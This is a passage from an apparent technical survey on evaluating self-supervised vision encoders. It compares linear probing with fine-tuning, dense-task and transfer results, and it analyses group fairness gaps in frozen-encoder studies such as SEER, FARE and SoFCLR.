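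Freezing the network lowered accuracy a lot. A network trained with all of ImageNet's labels averaged 65.6% after fine-tuning and 57.3% with linear heads. Freezing also changed how the methods ranked. BigGAN, an image generator, contains a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. With linear heads, this network averaged 43.3%, ahead of two self-supervised methods that learn from the arrangement of image patches, but both methods clearly beat it after fine-tuning. The Kendall correlation between linear and fine-tuned scores was low on many of the medical, satellite and computer-generated tasks. Zhai and colleagues concluded that linear evaluation is "a poor proxy for overall reduced sample complexity", meaning a poor guide to how many labels an encoder will save.

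This conclusion applies to encoders intended for fine-tuning. It leaves open whether linear accuracy on ImageNet predicts linear accuracy on other datasets. Zhai and colleagues could not test that because many of their networks had already been trained on ImageNet's labels.

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, measured the saving in labels directly. Suppose a fine-tuned encoder reaches some accuracy with n labels, and the same network trained from random weights needs n̂ labels to match it. The utility of the self-supervised training is then

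$$U(n)=\frac{\hat n}{n}-1$$

If pretraining lets 100 labels give the accuracy that would otherwise take 500, the utility is 4. Newell and Deng generated images of ten kinds of object, which let them control the difficulty and produce as many labels as they wanted. They compared four methods: AMDIM and CMC, which are contrastive; Rotation, which predicts how far an image has been turned; and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images.

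AMDIM had the best linear accuracy on seven of eight versions of the dataset. On the hardest version, it scored 74.5%, compared with 69.0% for CMC, 32.9% for Rotation and 31.5% for the autoencoder. After fine-tuning, however, AMDIM consistently saved fewer labels than CMC or Rotation, even though Rotation's linear accuracy never reached 40%. The best method also varied by task, with CMC best for recognising objects and their orientation, Rotation for outlining them, and AMDIM for estimating depth.

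Four methods are too few for a reliable rank correlation, and the main network was small, with images only 64 pixels wide for the recognition tests. The number of labels may also explain part of the mismatch. The linear heads were trained on every available label, whereas fine-tuning reduced the need for labels mainly when they were scarce. As the risk decomposition showed, the ranking of encoders can change when labels become scarce.

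### Masked autoencoders and non-linear features

The disagreement became clearer in 2021, when *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues) introduced MAE, which hides three-quarters of each image during training. The table compares MAE with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, using the same large vision transformer architecture for both. Every test except the linear one fine-tunes the encoder.

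| Test | MoCo v3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear head | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Finding objects in COCO photographs (average precision) | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Segmenting ADE20K scenes (mean intersection over union) | 49.1 | 53.6 |

Average precision rewards a system for finding objects and drawing accurate boxes around them. Segmentation labels every pixel, and its score is intersection over union averaged over classes. For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that either covers.

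He and colleagues also found that some design choices greatly affect linear accuracy but barely change accuracy after fine-tuning. Deepening MAE's decoder from one block of layers to eight raised linear accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. They attribute this to the encoder's last layers, which specialise in reconstructing pixels when the decoder is shallow. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to the new task, but linear evaluation keeps them fixed.

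To find out how much fine-tuning MAE needs, He and colleagues fine-tuned only the end of the network. Fine-tuning half of the last block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%, and fine-tuning the whole block raised it to 81.0%. MoCo v3 trailed MAE with even one block fine-tuned, and by 2.6 points with four. They concluded that linear evaluation misses "strong but non-linear features". MAE's features are a real but less extreme case of the exclusive-or example, and the gains from attentive probing suggest that a better head can recover part of the difference without changing the encoder.

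However, He et al. go too far in calling linear and fine-tuned scores "largely uncorrelated". Across the 19 versions of MAE in their main experiments, the Spearman correlation between the two scores is about 0.35. This is weak, but 16 of the 19 fine-tuned scores lie between 84.0% and 85.3%, so chance variation between training runs could easily reorder them.

### Twenty-six encoders under one recipe

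Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, compared 26 encoders, all ResNet-50s or base-size vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. They scored each encoder on ImageNet with nearest neighbours, with a linear head, and by fine-tuning separately on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. They then scored it on eleven other datasets with nearest neighbours, linear heads and full fine-tuning.

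For each test, Marks and colleagues chose one set of typical settings and used it for every encoder, so that differences between recipes would not affect the comparison. They normalised the features for the linear and nearest-neighbour tests.

Linear accuracy on ImageNet best predicted how encoders ranked on the other datasets, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.85, followed by nearest-neighbour accuracy at 0.84. The difference is negligible, since a single correlation of 0.85 among 26 encoders has a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.93. On ImageNet, the two tests ranked the encoders almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

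A correlation of 0.85 can still lead to many wrong choices. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two tests rank about one pair of encoders in six in opposite orders. Most of those pairs will have similar scores, but researchers introducing a new method are mostly comparing encoders with similar scores.

The average also favours linear evaluation, because two of the three tests on the other datasets keep the encoder frozen. The best predictor of fine-tuned performance was fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels. Marks and colleagues suggest this is because the linear and nearest-neighbour tests normalised the features but fine-tuning did not, and because most of the other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet did worse than all the tests that need less compute, including linear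 evaluation. Zhai and colleagues' doubts about linear evaluation are therefore partly justified, but replacing it with full fine-tuning on ImageNet would make the predictions worse.

The correlations also depended on the type of dataset. On datasets with new categories, the models' nearest-neighbour ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, 0.95 with linear accuracy and 0.62 with accuracy after full fine-tuning. It made little difference whether the categories were broad or as narrow as individual species. Every correlation was lower when the images showed ImageNet's categories in a different visual style. The correlation between full fine-tuning accuracy on ImageNet and on the other datasets, for example, was 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles.

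Marks and colleagues also question He and colleagues' account of non-linear features. In their data, masked and other generative methods gain more from fine-tuning than contrastive ones, but the generative methods mostly use vision transformers, while many of the older contrastive encoders are ResNets. Two methods without pixel reconstruction, DINO and MoCo v3, were available in both architectures. The transformer version of each had higher fine-tuned accuracy than its linear score would predict, and the ResNet version had lower. Marks and colleagues conclude that architecture explains the difference better than training method does.

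This probably explains much of the pattern across the 26 encoders, but it can't explain the table above, where MoCo v3 and MAE swap ranks despite using the same transformer. Two methods also provide limited evidence for separating the effects of architecture and training, especially since neither is a masked autoencoder. Both architecture and training seem to matter.

### Detection, segmentation and other dense tasks

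Marks and colleagues tested only classification. Many applications require locating things in an image as well as identifying them, and a head that takes one vector for the whole image tests location only indirectly. Tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image are called dense tasks.

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) tested 13 self-supervised encoders on 40 tasks. All the encoders were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so differences in architecture can't affect the results. The published scores give the following rank correlations with linear accuracy on ImageNet.

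| Use of the encoder | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear heads, average over 11 datasets | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning, average over the same datasets | 0.78 |
| Finding objects, lenient scoring | 0.50 |
| Estimating which way surfaces face | 0.46 |
| Finding objects, strict scoring | 0.19 |
| Segmenting scenes | 0.19 |
| Classifying skin lesions from 20 examples per class | −0.16 |

Both object-detection scores come from the same detectors, with most of the encoder frozen. Lenient scoring accepts a box if its intersection over union with the true box is at least half, while strict scoring averages results over that threshold and more demanding ones. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy drops from 0.50 under lenient scoring to 0.19 under strict scoring, which suggests that ImageNet accuracy better predicts whether an encoder recognises an object than how exactly it locates one.

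These figures are rough because they come from only 13 encoders, and the 95% interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. The ImageNet scores also came from the original papers, which used different recipes. But individual reversals are large. PCL-v1 had the lowest average accuracy with linear heads but the best segmentation score. On skin lesions, MoCo-v1 reached 53.8% and SwAV 47.1%, although SwAV led by almost 15 points on ImageNet.

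Ericsson and colleagues also tried to reconstruct images from the encoders' features. The self-supervised encoders preserved colour less well than a supervised one, probably because of the colour distortion in their training. Ericsson and colleagues advise caution wherever colour matters to a decision.

An encoder can get better at classification and worse at dense tasks during the same training run. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the encoder of that name, tracks two linear heads during training. One classifies ImageNet photographs from the class token, and the other segments scenes from the patch features. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout. Segmentation performance peaked after about 200,000 steps and then declined, and for the seven-billion-parameter encoder it fell below its early level.

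The patch representations had become less local. Early in training, a patch resembled other patches of the same object, but later it also resembled many unrelated patches. Patches also became more similar to the class token. These changes don't hurt a head that uses only the class token, but they remove information that a head needs to label each patch.

DINOv3's developers repaired the damage with a method they call Gram anchoring. Let X_S be a matrix whose rows are the current network's patch representations, scaled to length 1, and let X_G be the same for a copy of the network saved early in training. The additional loss is

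$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\big\lVert X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\big\rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of these products is the similarity between two patches, so the loss pulls the pattern of similarities back to its earlier state while leaving the representations free to change. In its best version, Gram anchoring raised the segmentation score on ADE20K from 50.3 to 55.7 and reduced the depth estimation error from 0.307 to 0.281, while linear accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. Choosing between the two encoders by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that scored 5.4 points lower on segmentation.

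The same paper compares DINOv3 with other large frozen encoders, using linear heads for both tasks.

| Encoder | Training | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | Images with text | 89.3% | 38.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1% | 42.7 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 88.4% | 55.9 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Imitation of several encoders | 88.0% | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 87.3% | 49.5 |
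| Web-DINO | Self-supervised | 85.9% | 42.7 |
| Franca | Self-supervised | 84.8% | 46.3 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.25, mainly because the encoders trained with text lead on ImageNet and do poorly at segmentation. Among the four self-supervised encoders, it is 0.8. Both heads are linear, so the restriction to linear heads can't explain why the two rankings differ. The heads do use different features as input and predict different things.

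The decline during training also occurs in methods other than DINOv3. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found that longer training could harm dense performance in all sixteen self-supervised methods they examined. They developed a measure that estimates dense performance without labels. Using it to choose among saved versions of an encoder improved segmentation scores by 3.0% on average.

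Training data can also affect dense tasks and classification differently. *Semantic Concentration for Self-Supervised Dense Representations Learning* (2025) reports results for DINO, iBOT and MUGS encoders trained for about nine more passes. Extra training on ImageNet changed little. Extra training on COCO, whose photographs usually show several objects, improved performance on dense tasks but lowered classification accuracy. A mixture of the two datasets gave results in between.

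A single dense score isn't enough to judge a model's patch representations either. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) separates two local properties: whether a patch's representation reveals what the patch looks like, and whether it matches the representation of the same spot in another view. The study used a version of Gram anchoring that takes its target similarities from a DINO encoder. In a base-size transformer, this greatly improved matching but had mixed effects on information about appearance. In a large transformer, it improved appearance information in the deeper layers but didn't consistently improve matching.

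### Newer encoders and other kinds of data

Recent results on classification are less favourable than those of Marks and colleagues. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) scored 46 modern vision transformers on nine ecology tasks, with images from drones, microscopes and camera traps. The encoders were frozen and the heads were simple, as in ordinary linear evaluation, but ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variance in ecology scores (a correlation of about 0.58). Ranking by ImageNet accuracy also misplaced 30% of the models that scored above 75% on ImageNet.

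Differences in training data may be one reason for the weaker relationship. All 26 encoders in the earlier study had learned from ImageNet, whereas newer encoders often learn from very different collections. *DINOv3* compares the same kind of network trained on unfiltered web images and on a selection that covered visual concepts more evenly. The network trained on the selection scored only 0.6 points higher on ImageNet (85.4% versus 84.8%) but 11.2 points higher on iNaturalist 2021 (81.3% versus 70.1%).

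Linear accuracy is also only a partial guide to how well an encoder works inside a larger system. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) tests encoders as the visual component of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A base-size vision transformer had higher linear accuracy than a small one, but the system built on it did worse overall. Similarly, the three larger versions of MaxViT, another architecture, beat the smallest under linear evaluation but led to systems that were weaker overall and worse at locating objects. Some encoders trained for dense tasks improved the complete system despite mediocre linear scores.

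The closest agreement comes from a test that changes only the head. *GENEB* (2026) compares 11 models of DNA sequences on 13 tasks, using both linear heads and heads with a hidden layer. Across all 143 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the two kinds of head was 0.964. Differences in task difficulty inflate this figure, because some tasks are easier with either head. The correlation between the models' average scores, which removes this effect, was still 0.973. On one task the correlation was negative, but the models' scores were so close together that their order was mostly noise.

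For these models, at least, restricting the head to a linear one reduces performance only slightly. Together with the 0.99 correlation between linear and nearest-neighbour rankings in Marks and colleagues' study, this suggests that replacing one simple head with another usually matters less than changing the images, the task or the part of the encoder that the head uses. Masked autoencoders are the main exception.

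### From rankings to accuracies

Even a perfect rank correlation would not show how accurate an encoder will be on a new dataset, because it depends only on the order of the encoders. If every encoder lost 40 points, the correlation would still be 1. Marks and colleagues found something close to this on photographs of birds and other wildlife, where encoders kept much the same order as on ImageNet but could be far less accurate.

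The accuracy gaps between encoders also change across datasets. In Ericsson and colleagues' results, BYOL led SimCLR-v2 by 2.6 points on ImageNet. With linear heads on other datasets, its lead was 7.5 points for aircraft and 1.6 for flowers. A hospital that needs 95% accuracy can use a ranking to decide which encoders to try first, but it has to test them on its own images to see whether any reaches 95%.

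Correlations also tend to be lower among the best encoders, because their scores are closer together. In Ericsson and colleagues' data, the correlation for average accuracy with linear heads falls from 0.89 across all 13 encoders to 0.68 across the seven that scored above 70% on ImageNet. For fine-tuning, it stays at about 0.78. A strong correlation that depends on including weak, outdated encoders helps little in choosing between two good ones.

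### Why average accuracy cannot rank encoders by group gap

All of these correlations concern average scores. Suppose a tenth of the people in a test set belong to Group B and the rest to Group A. One encoder's head is right for 91% of Group A and 81% of Group B, or 90% overall. A second encoder's head is right for 93% of Group A and 73% of Group B, or 91% overall. The second encoder ranks higher, but its accuracy gap between the groups is twice as large. With an overall accuracy of 90%, Group B's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Measures that give every class equal weight, such as the one Stevens uses, do not solve this, because they do not give groups of people equal weight.

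Average accuracy can fail to predict the gap even if it predicts each group's accuracy almost perfectly. Let a and b be the accuracies of two equally large groups, which vary from one encoder to another. The covariance between the overall accuracy and the gap is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2},\,a-b\right)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)-\mathrm{Var}(b)}{2}$$

If the two groups' accuracies vary equally across encoders, overall accuracy is uncorrelated with the gap between them. For example, suppose each group's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points and the correlation between the two is 0.95. Overall accuracy then has a correlation of 0.99 with each group's accuracy and zero with the gap. The gap has a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

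Better encoders will tend to have smaller gaps if accuracy varies more across encoders for the worse-served group than for the other group, and larger gaps if it varies less. This can differ between tasks and populations, so researchers have to score each group separately. A gap in true-positive rates is even harder to predict from accuracy, because it also depends on the head's offset.

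## Published fairness comparisons that rest on frozen encoders

Several studies score groups separately, and some conclude that one way of training encoders is fairer than another. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) make the boldest claim in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They trained SEER, a family of convolutional networks with up to ten billion parameters, on a billion public Instagram images picked at random from outside the EU. They used SwAV, a method in which the network learns to predict the cluster of one view of an image from another view. They describe the resulting models as "more fair, less harmful and less biased" than supervised models.

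Three of their tests compare groups. Only one keeps the encoder frozen, and none is linear evaluation.

### Matching faces by gender

The frozen test uses retrieval. Goyal and colleagues took faces from 2,982 videos in Casual Conversations, a dataset whose participants stated their own age and gender. For each face, they searched 24,108 photographs in UTKFace, another face dataset, for the one with the most similar representation and checked whether the two gender labels matched. The table gives the percentage of faces for which they did.

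| Encoder | Training images | Women | Men | Gap | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | 67.5 | 91.8 | 24.3 | 58.2 |
| SwAV | ImageNet | 62.1 | 93.0 | 30.9 | 50.3 |
| SEER, same architecture | Instagram | 86.7 | 96.1 | 9.4 | 78.2 |
| SEER, ten billion parameters | Instagram | 93.9 | 95.8 | 1.9 | 90.3 |

With SEER, the gap between women and men almost disappeared because accuracy rose by 26 points for women and slightly for men.

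But self-supervision doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Among the first three encoders, which share an architecture, replacing the ImageNet labels with SwAV widened the gap from 24 to 31 points, and then replacing ImageNet with Instagram images narrowed it to 9. The improvement therefore came from the images, either their number or their content. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the images and the size of the network explain it. They did not test a supervised network trained on similar photographs of people, which might do as well.

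Retrieval has no trained head, but it still depends on labelled data because it is nearest-neighbour evaluation with k = 1 and UTKFace as the labelled set. An error occurs when the closest labelled face belongs to someone of another gender, so a different collection of faces could change the gap even if the encoder stayed the same.

### SEER after fine-tuning

For the second test, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned each network on the same part of ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet. They then recorded the labels that each network gave, with at least 10% confidence, to the Casual Conversations faces. The supervised network gave animal labels to 6.0% of the faces of lighter-skinned women, compared with 0.1% for the largest SEER network. Self-supervision may explain part of this difference, because SwAV trained on ImageNet also had a low rate, 0.2%.

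The same test shows that an encoder can improve results for every group while widening the gap between them. The share of darker-skinned women who received the label "face" or "people" rose from 37.4% with the supervised network to 93.0% with the largest SEER network. For darker-skinned men it rose from 29.5% to 57.2%, so the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 36. Competition between labels may explain part of the gap. The test counts "beard" in a separate category with "makeup" and "khimar", and 73% of darker-skinned men received labels from that category, compared with 20% of darker-skinned women.

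Some of the groups are very small. The largest SEER network gave the label "prison" to 1.6% of people over 70 but to at most 0.2% of any other group. Most of the percentages for this age group are multiples of 1/62, which suggests that it contains 62 images and that the 1.6% represents a single photograph.

The third test uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from 289 homes in 54 countries. Goyal and colleagues again fine-tuned the networks on images from ImageNet-22K, then measured how often the correct object was among a network's top five predictions.

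| Household income | Supervised | Largest SEER | Gain | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48.3% | 59.7% | 11.4 points | 22% |
| Medium | 67.2% | 78.5% | 11.3 points | 34% |
| High | 77.9% | 86.6% | 8.7 points | 39% |

Goyal and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose by 24% in relative terms for low-income homes and by 11% for high-income homes. But SEER removed a larger share of the errors for high-income homes, so by that measure they benefited more. The gap between high- and low-income homes shrank only from 29.6 to 26.9 percentage points, and the gap between Europe and Africa from 22.0 to 19.7. SEER is clearly more accurate for poor households, but the evidence that its accuracy is more equal across groups is weak.

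Both tests changed the encoder's weights, so the results also reflect the images used for fine-tuning. ImageNet's photographs come mostly from Western countries, which could explain some of the remaining gap on Dollar Street.

The DINOv2 and DINOv3 reports also use Dollar Street. Both encoders still recognise objects less accurately in low-income homes than in high-income ones, and in Africa than in Europe, even though encoders have become much more accurate overall.

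### Social associations without a classifier

Another kind of test measures which images an encoder represents as similar. For example, an encoder might represent photographs of women as more similar to pictures of family life than to pictures of careers, and do the reverse for photographs of men. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) measured such associations in 11 self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders. The training task influenced how many associations an encoder acquired and which ones, and contrastive encoders were more prone to them. The encoders were trained without class labels, so labels cannot have caused these associations.

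These results describe the representation without a trained head, but they don't predict a head's group gap. Rescaling the features can greatly change which images are closest together, even when an unpenalised head can still produce the same predictions. The weight a head gives a direction can also differ greatly from that direction's contribution to similarity.

### Contrastive methods that hide the group

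Fairness-aware contrastive methods are designed to remove gender from the representation so that no head can use it. This is nearly the opposite of what an encoder must do to score well on SEER's retrieval test, which is to represent gender clearly for everyone.

The usual benchmark is the CelebA task from the FairSplit experiments, which is to predict the label "attractive", usually with "male" as the sensitive attribute. The task is subjective and artificial, but the two labels are strongly related. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotators called 68% of the women and 28% of the men in the training set attractive.

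Ordinary contrastive training gives an encoder a reason to represent gender. It has to pick out an image's partner from a batch of candidates, and knowing the gender rules out about half of them. Nielsen and Nguyen (2024), in *An Attention-Based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning*, try to remove this advantage by weighting the candidates. The loss for image i in their method, FARE, is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{e^{s_{ii}}+\sum_j p_{ij}\,e^{s_{ij}}}$$

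where s_ij is the similarity between one view of image i and another view of image j, divided by the temperature. The weights p_ij add up to 1 and depend only on the sensitive attributes of the two people. A variant called SparseFARE sets the weight to zero when these attributes are very different. If all the remaining candidates belong to the same group as image i, knowing the group no longer helps to find the partner.

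Other methods pursue the same goal differently:

- FairCL edits each photograph to change the sensitive attribute, then treats the original and the edited copy as a matching pair.
- FSCL, by Park and colleagues, compares each image only with others from the same group. The main version also uses the task labels, but a modified version does without them.
- SoFCLR, which Qi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduce, trains a small second network to predict the group from the representation, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. In their experiments it needed group labels for only 5% of the training images.

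The table gives results for predicting "attractive" from frozen ResNet-18 encoders. The gap is the equalised odds gap, which averages the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, in percentage points. The last column is a benchmark explained below.

| Study and groups | Method | Accuracy | Gap | SimCLR with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Nguyen, gender and age | SimCLR | 77.7% | 39.6 | |
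| | FairCL | 74.1% | 24.5 | 67.1% |
| | FARE | 73.7% | 23.5 | 66.4% |
| | SparseFARE | 70.4% | 18.7 | 63.1% |
| Park and colleagues, gender | SimCLR | 75.7% | 29.4 | |
| | FSCL without task labels | 74.6% | 14.8 | 62.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, gender | SimCLR | 80.1% | 26.6 | |
| | SoFCLR | 80.0% | 14.9 | 66.9% |

These gaps are comparable only within a study. Nielsen and Nguyen divide people into four groups by gender and age and report the largest gap between any two groups, while the other studies compare only men and women. Park and colleagues use a head with one hidden layer instead of a linear one. Even SimCLR's accuracy differs by more than four points between studies. The FairCL result comes from an earlier paper, in which the method had group labels for only some of the images.

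The more recent *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a still smaller gap. It trains its encoder with group labels but no task labels, then fits a logistic regression head. The equalised odds gap between men and women was 6.5 points with a regulariser that takes group labels into account and 31.4 with one that ignores them. The group-aware version reached 75.7% accuracy. For predicting "big nose", its gap was 3.6 points, compared with 27.0 for the other version, and its accuracy was 81.5%.

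### Did the gap shrink only because accuracy fell?

A head can always reduce its equalised odds gap by making worse decisions. Suppose it replaces a random share q of its decisions with coin flips. Every group's true-positive and false-positive rates then move towards 50%, and every gap shrinks to 1 − q times its original size. If the original accuracy is a, the new accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,a+\tfrac{q}{2}$$

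The last column of the table applies this to SimCLR, with q chosen to match each method's gap. To reach SparseFARE's gap of 18.7, SimCLR would need coin flips for 53% of its decisions, and its accuracy would fall to 63.1%. SparseFARE's accuracy is 70.4%, about seven points higher. All the other methods also beat this crude alternative at their own gaps.

The loss of accuracy comes partly from the task. Nielsen and Nguyen also tested coloured images of handwritten digits, where the sensitive attribute is a background colour unrelated to the digit. Hiding the colour did not reduce accuracy there, and SparseFARE scored 86.4%, compared with 84.1% for ordinary contrastive training. On CelebA, however, gender and age help to predict the label. The rule "attractive if young and female" is right for 72% of the training images, judging by Park and colleagues' counts. A classifier cannot use this rule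 if the encoder hides both attributes.

SoFCLR's result is the most impressive in this respect, because its gap fell by 12 points with almost no loss of accuracy. For every method, Qi and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy within about 1% of a supervised reference, then compared fairness. The accuracies are therefore similar partly by design, but this is a sensible way to compare methods that trade accuracy for fairness.

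### The head learns from the same imbalance

None of this shows how much of SimCLR's gap comes from its representation. The head learns from labelled CelebA images, in which attractiveness and gender are strongly related. If the representation encodes gender, the head can lower its training loss by using it.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the other features are independent of gender among people with the same label. The best prediction then combines the evidence from those features with the share of positives in the person's group:

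$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid z,A)}{P(Y=0\mid z,A)}=\log\frac{P(z\mid Y=1)}{P(z\mid Y=0)}+\log\frac{\pi_A}{1-\pi_A}$$

Here z stands for the other features and π_A for the share of positives in group A. With the CelebA shares of 68% and 28%, the last term multiplies the odds for a woman by 5.6 compared with those for a man. Features that give a man a 40% probability of being called attractive give a woman a 79% probability. If the head's training data had equal shares of positives for men and women, this difference would vanish without any change to the encoder.

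A smaller gap for SparseFARE or SoFCLR could therefore mean that its representation makes gender harder for the head to use. The gap doesn't show that SimCLR's representation lacks the information needed for fairer decisions, since a head trained on different data might use that information. Experiments that retrain only the head test this possibility directly.

The experiments on UTKFace have a similar problem. Park and colleagues used gender as the task label and ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. They deliberately made the training set imbalanced but kept the test set balanced. In the most extreme version, one ethnic group had four times as many men as women in training, and the other had the reverse. Stronger imbalance led to larger gaps, and their own method was the least affected. But the encoder and the head were trained on the same imbalanced images, so the experiment cannot show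 which of them caused the gaps to grow.

Small groups add uncertainty that averages over repeated runs don't capture. Park and colleagues excluded "heavy make-up" as a task because the test set has only 22 men with that label. Nielsen and Nguyen's four groups include older men, of whom annotators labelled only 7% attractive. CelebA's test set of about 20,000 images would have roughly 210 older men labelled attractive if its proportions matched the training set's. Their true-positive rate would be uncertain by up to about 7 points either way, and the equalised odds gap by about half as much. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the 21-point difference between SimCLR and SparseFARE, but more than enough to explain the one-point difference between FairCL and FARE.

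### Trying a second head

Each CelebA score above comes from one kind of head. In theory, if SoFCLR's second network is powerful enough and training finds the best solution, the representation contains no information about the group, and every head has a demographic parity gap of zero. SoFCLR's measured gap was 36.5 points, against 45.0 for SimCLR, which means that the SoFCLR head's decisions alone identify a person's gender with 68% balanced accuracy. Another head could make more use of the gender information in the representation.

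*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) compares two heads on the same encoders, which few papers do. The encoders are versions of CLIP trained to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from retinal images and clinical notes. One head is an ordinary linear classifier trained on labelled images. The other is a "zero-shot" head, which compares the image's representation with those of written descriptions of the classes. It is effectively linear too, but its weights come from the text encoder rather than from labelled images.

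The table gives demographic parity gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs. FairCLIP, an earlier fairness method, trains a separate encoder for each attribute, while FairEnc uses one encoder for all four.

| Attribute | CLIP, zero-shot | FairCLIP, zero-shot | FairEnc, zero-shot | CLIP, trained head | FairCLIP, trained head | FairEnc, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 9.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
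| Gender | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Ethnicity | 5.3 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 11.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Language | 10.1 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 15.7 | 6.0 |

Changing the head reverses four of the eight comparisons with CLIP. FairCLIP has a smaller gap than CLIP for race and language with the zero-shot head, but a larger one with the trained head. With the trained head, FairEnc loses its advantage over CLIP for gender and gains one for ethnicity. Standard deviations between runs are as high as 5.5 points, so any one of these reversals could be due to chance. FairEnc keeps its advantage for race and language with both heads, which is stronger evidence for those two attributes than a result from a single head.

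The second dataset, collected in Egypt, is a harder test because it uses a different kind of retinal image. Elhabebe and colleagues trained new linear heads on it. FairEnc had a smaller parity gap than CLIP for both gender (1.1 points against 2.2) and age (1.9 against 4.2), even though it was not trained to hide age. But its AUROC was also lower, at 71.7% compared with 75.1%, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect a weaker classifier.

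### The case for a fixed head

Researchers who use linear evaluation have a good defence. If two encoders are tested with the same kind of head, the same labelled data and the same settings, any reliable difference in the gap must come from the encoders. Training the head on imbalanced data is also realistic, because many people who download an encoder will use whatever labels they have. An encoder that gives them a smaller gap is useful even if a more careful user could have closed the gap another way.

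The defence justifies a comparison under one set of conditions. To see why it may not extend to others, split the gap G for encoder f and labelled data S into an average effect of the encoder, an average effect of the data and an interaction between them:

$$G(f,S)=\alpha_f+\beta_S+\gamma_{f,S}$$

Comparing two encoders on the same data cancels β_S, which is the same for both, but not γ, which measures how strongly a particular encoder responds to particular data. For example, two encoders might have gaps of 30 and 15 points when the head is trained on imbalanced data, but both have gaps of 5 points when it is trained on balanced data. The second encoder would be safer for someone with imbalanced data, but neither would be fairer for someone who can balance it.

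Identical settings can also favour one encoder, as when MoCo v3 lost 25 points of accuracy under DINO's recipe. Nielsen and Nguyen trained every CelebA head for ten passes through the data, which may be enough for some encoders and too few for others. Stopping too early could change the gap between groups as well as the accuracy.

Still, some differences between encoders are too large to dismiss. Qi and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on either UTKFace or CelebA, then trained linear heads on UTKFace to predict gender. The equalised odds gap between age groups was 19.6 points for the encoder trained on UTKFace and 6.9 for the one trained on CelebA. The CelebA encoder was also more accurate (89.0% against 85.7%). SoFCLR reduced the gaps to 15.4 and 4.5 points, respectively. As with SEER, the images used to train the encoder mattered more than the training method. CelebA has about 20 times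 as many images as the UTKFace training set, so a good general-purpose encoder may sometimes reduce group gaps more than a method designed to hide the group.

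## Experiments that keep the encoder and change the classifier's training data

The heads in the previous section's CelebA comparisons were trained on labels linked to gender or age. A researcher can measure how much of a gap comes from those labels by freezing one encoder and training two heads on it, one on data with the link and one on data without it. Both heads use the same representations, so any difference in their performance on the same test images comes from how they were trained.

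Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation if it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. One example is the link between hair colour and gender in celebrity photographs. Much of the evidence below comes from digits, birds and satellite images, where the link is easier to control exactly.

### Linear head bias and shift sensitivity

In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared two classifier heads as part of their evaluation. They trained eight kinds of encoder on only the original training data: three self-supervised ones (SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL), four autoencoders and one supervised network. They then froze each encoder f and trained a head c_i on the original data and a head c_o on a sample of shifted data, in which the spurious correlation is absent or the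 images come from a new source.

Let acc_i and acc_o be accuracy on the original and the shifted test images. Someone who keeps the original head sees accuracy drop by

$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i)$$

The linear head bias b is the part of this drop that retraining the head recovers, and the shift sensitivity s is the part that remains:

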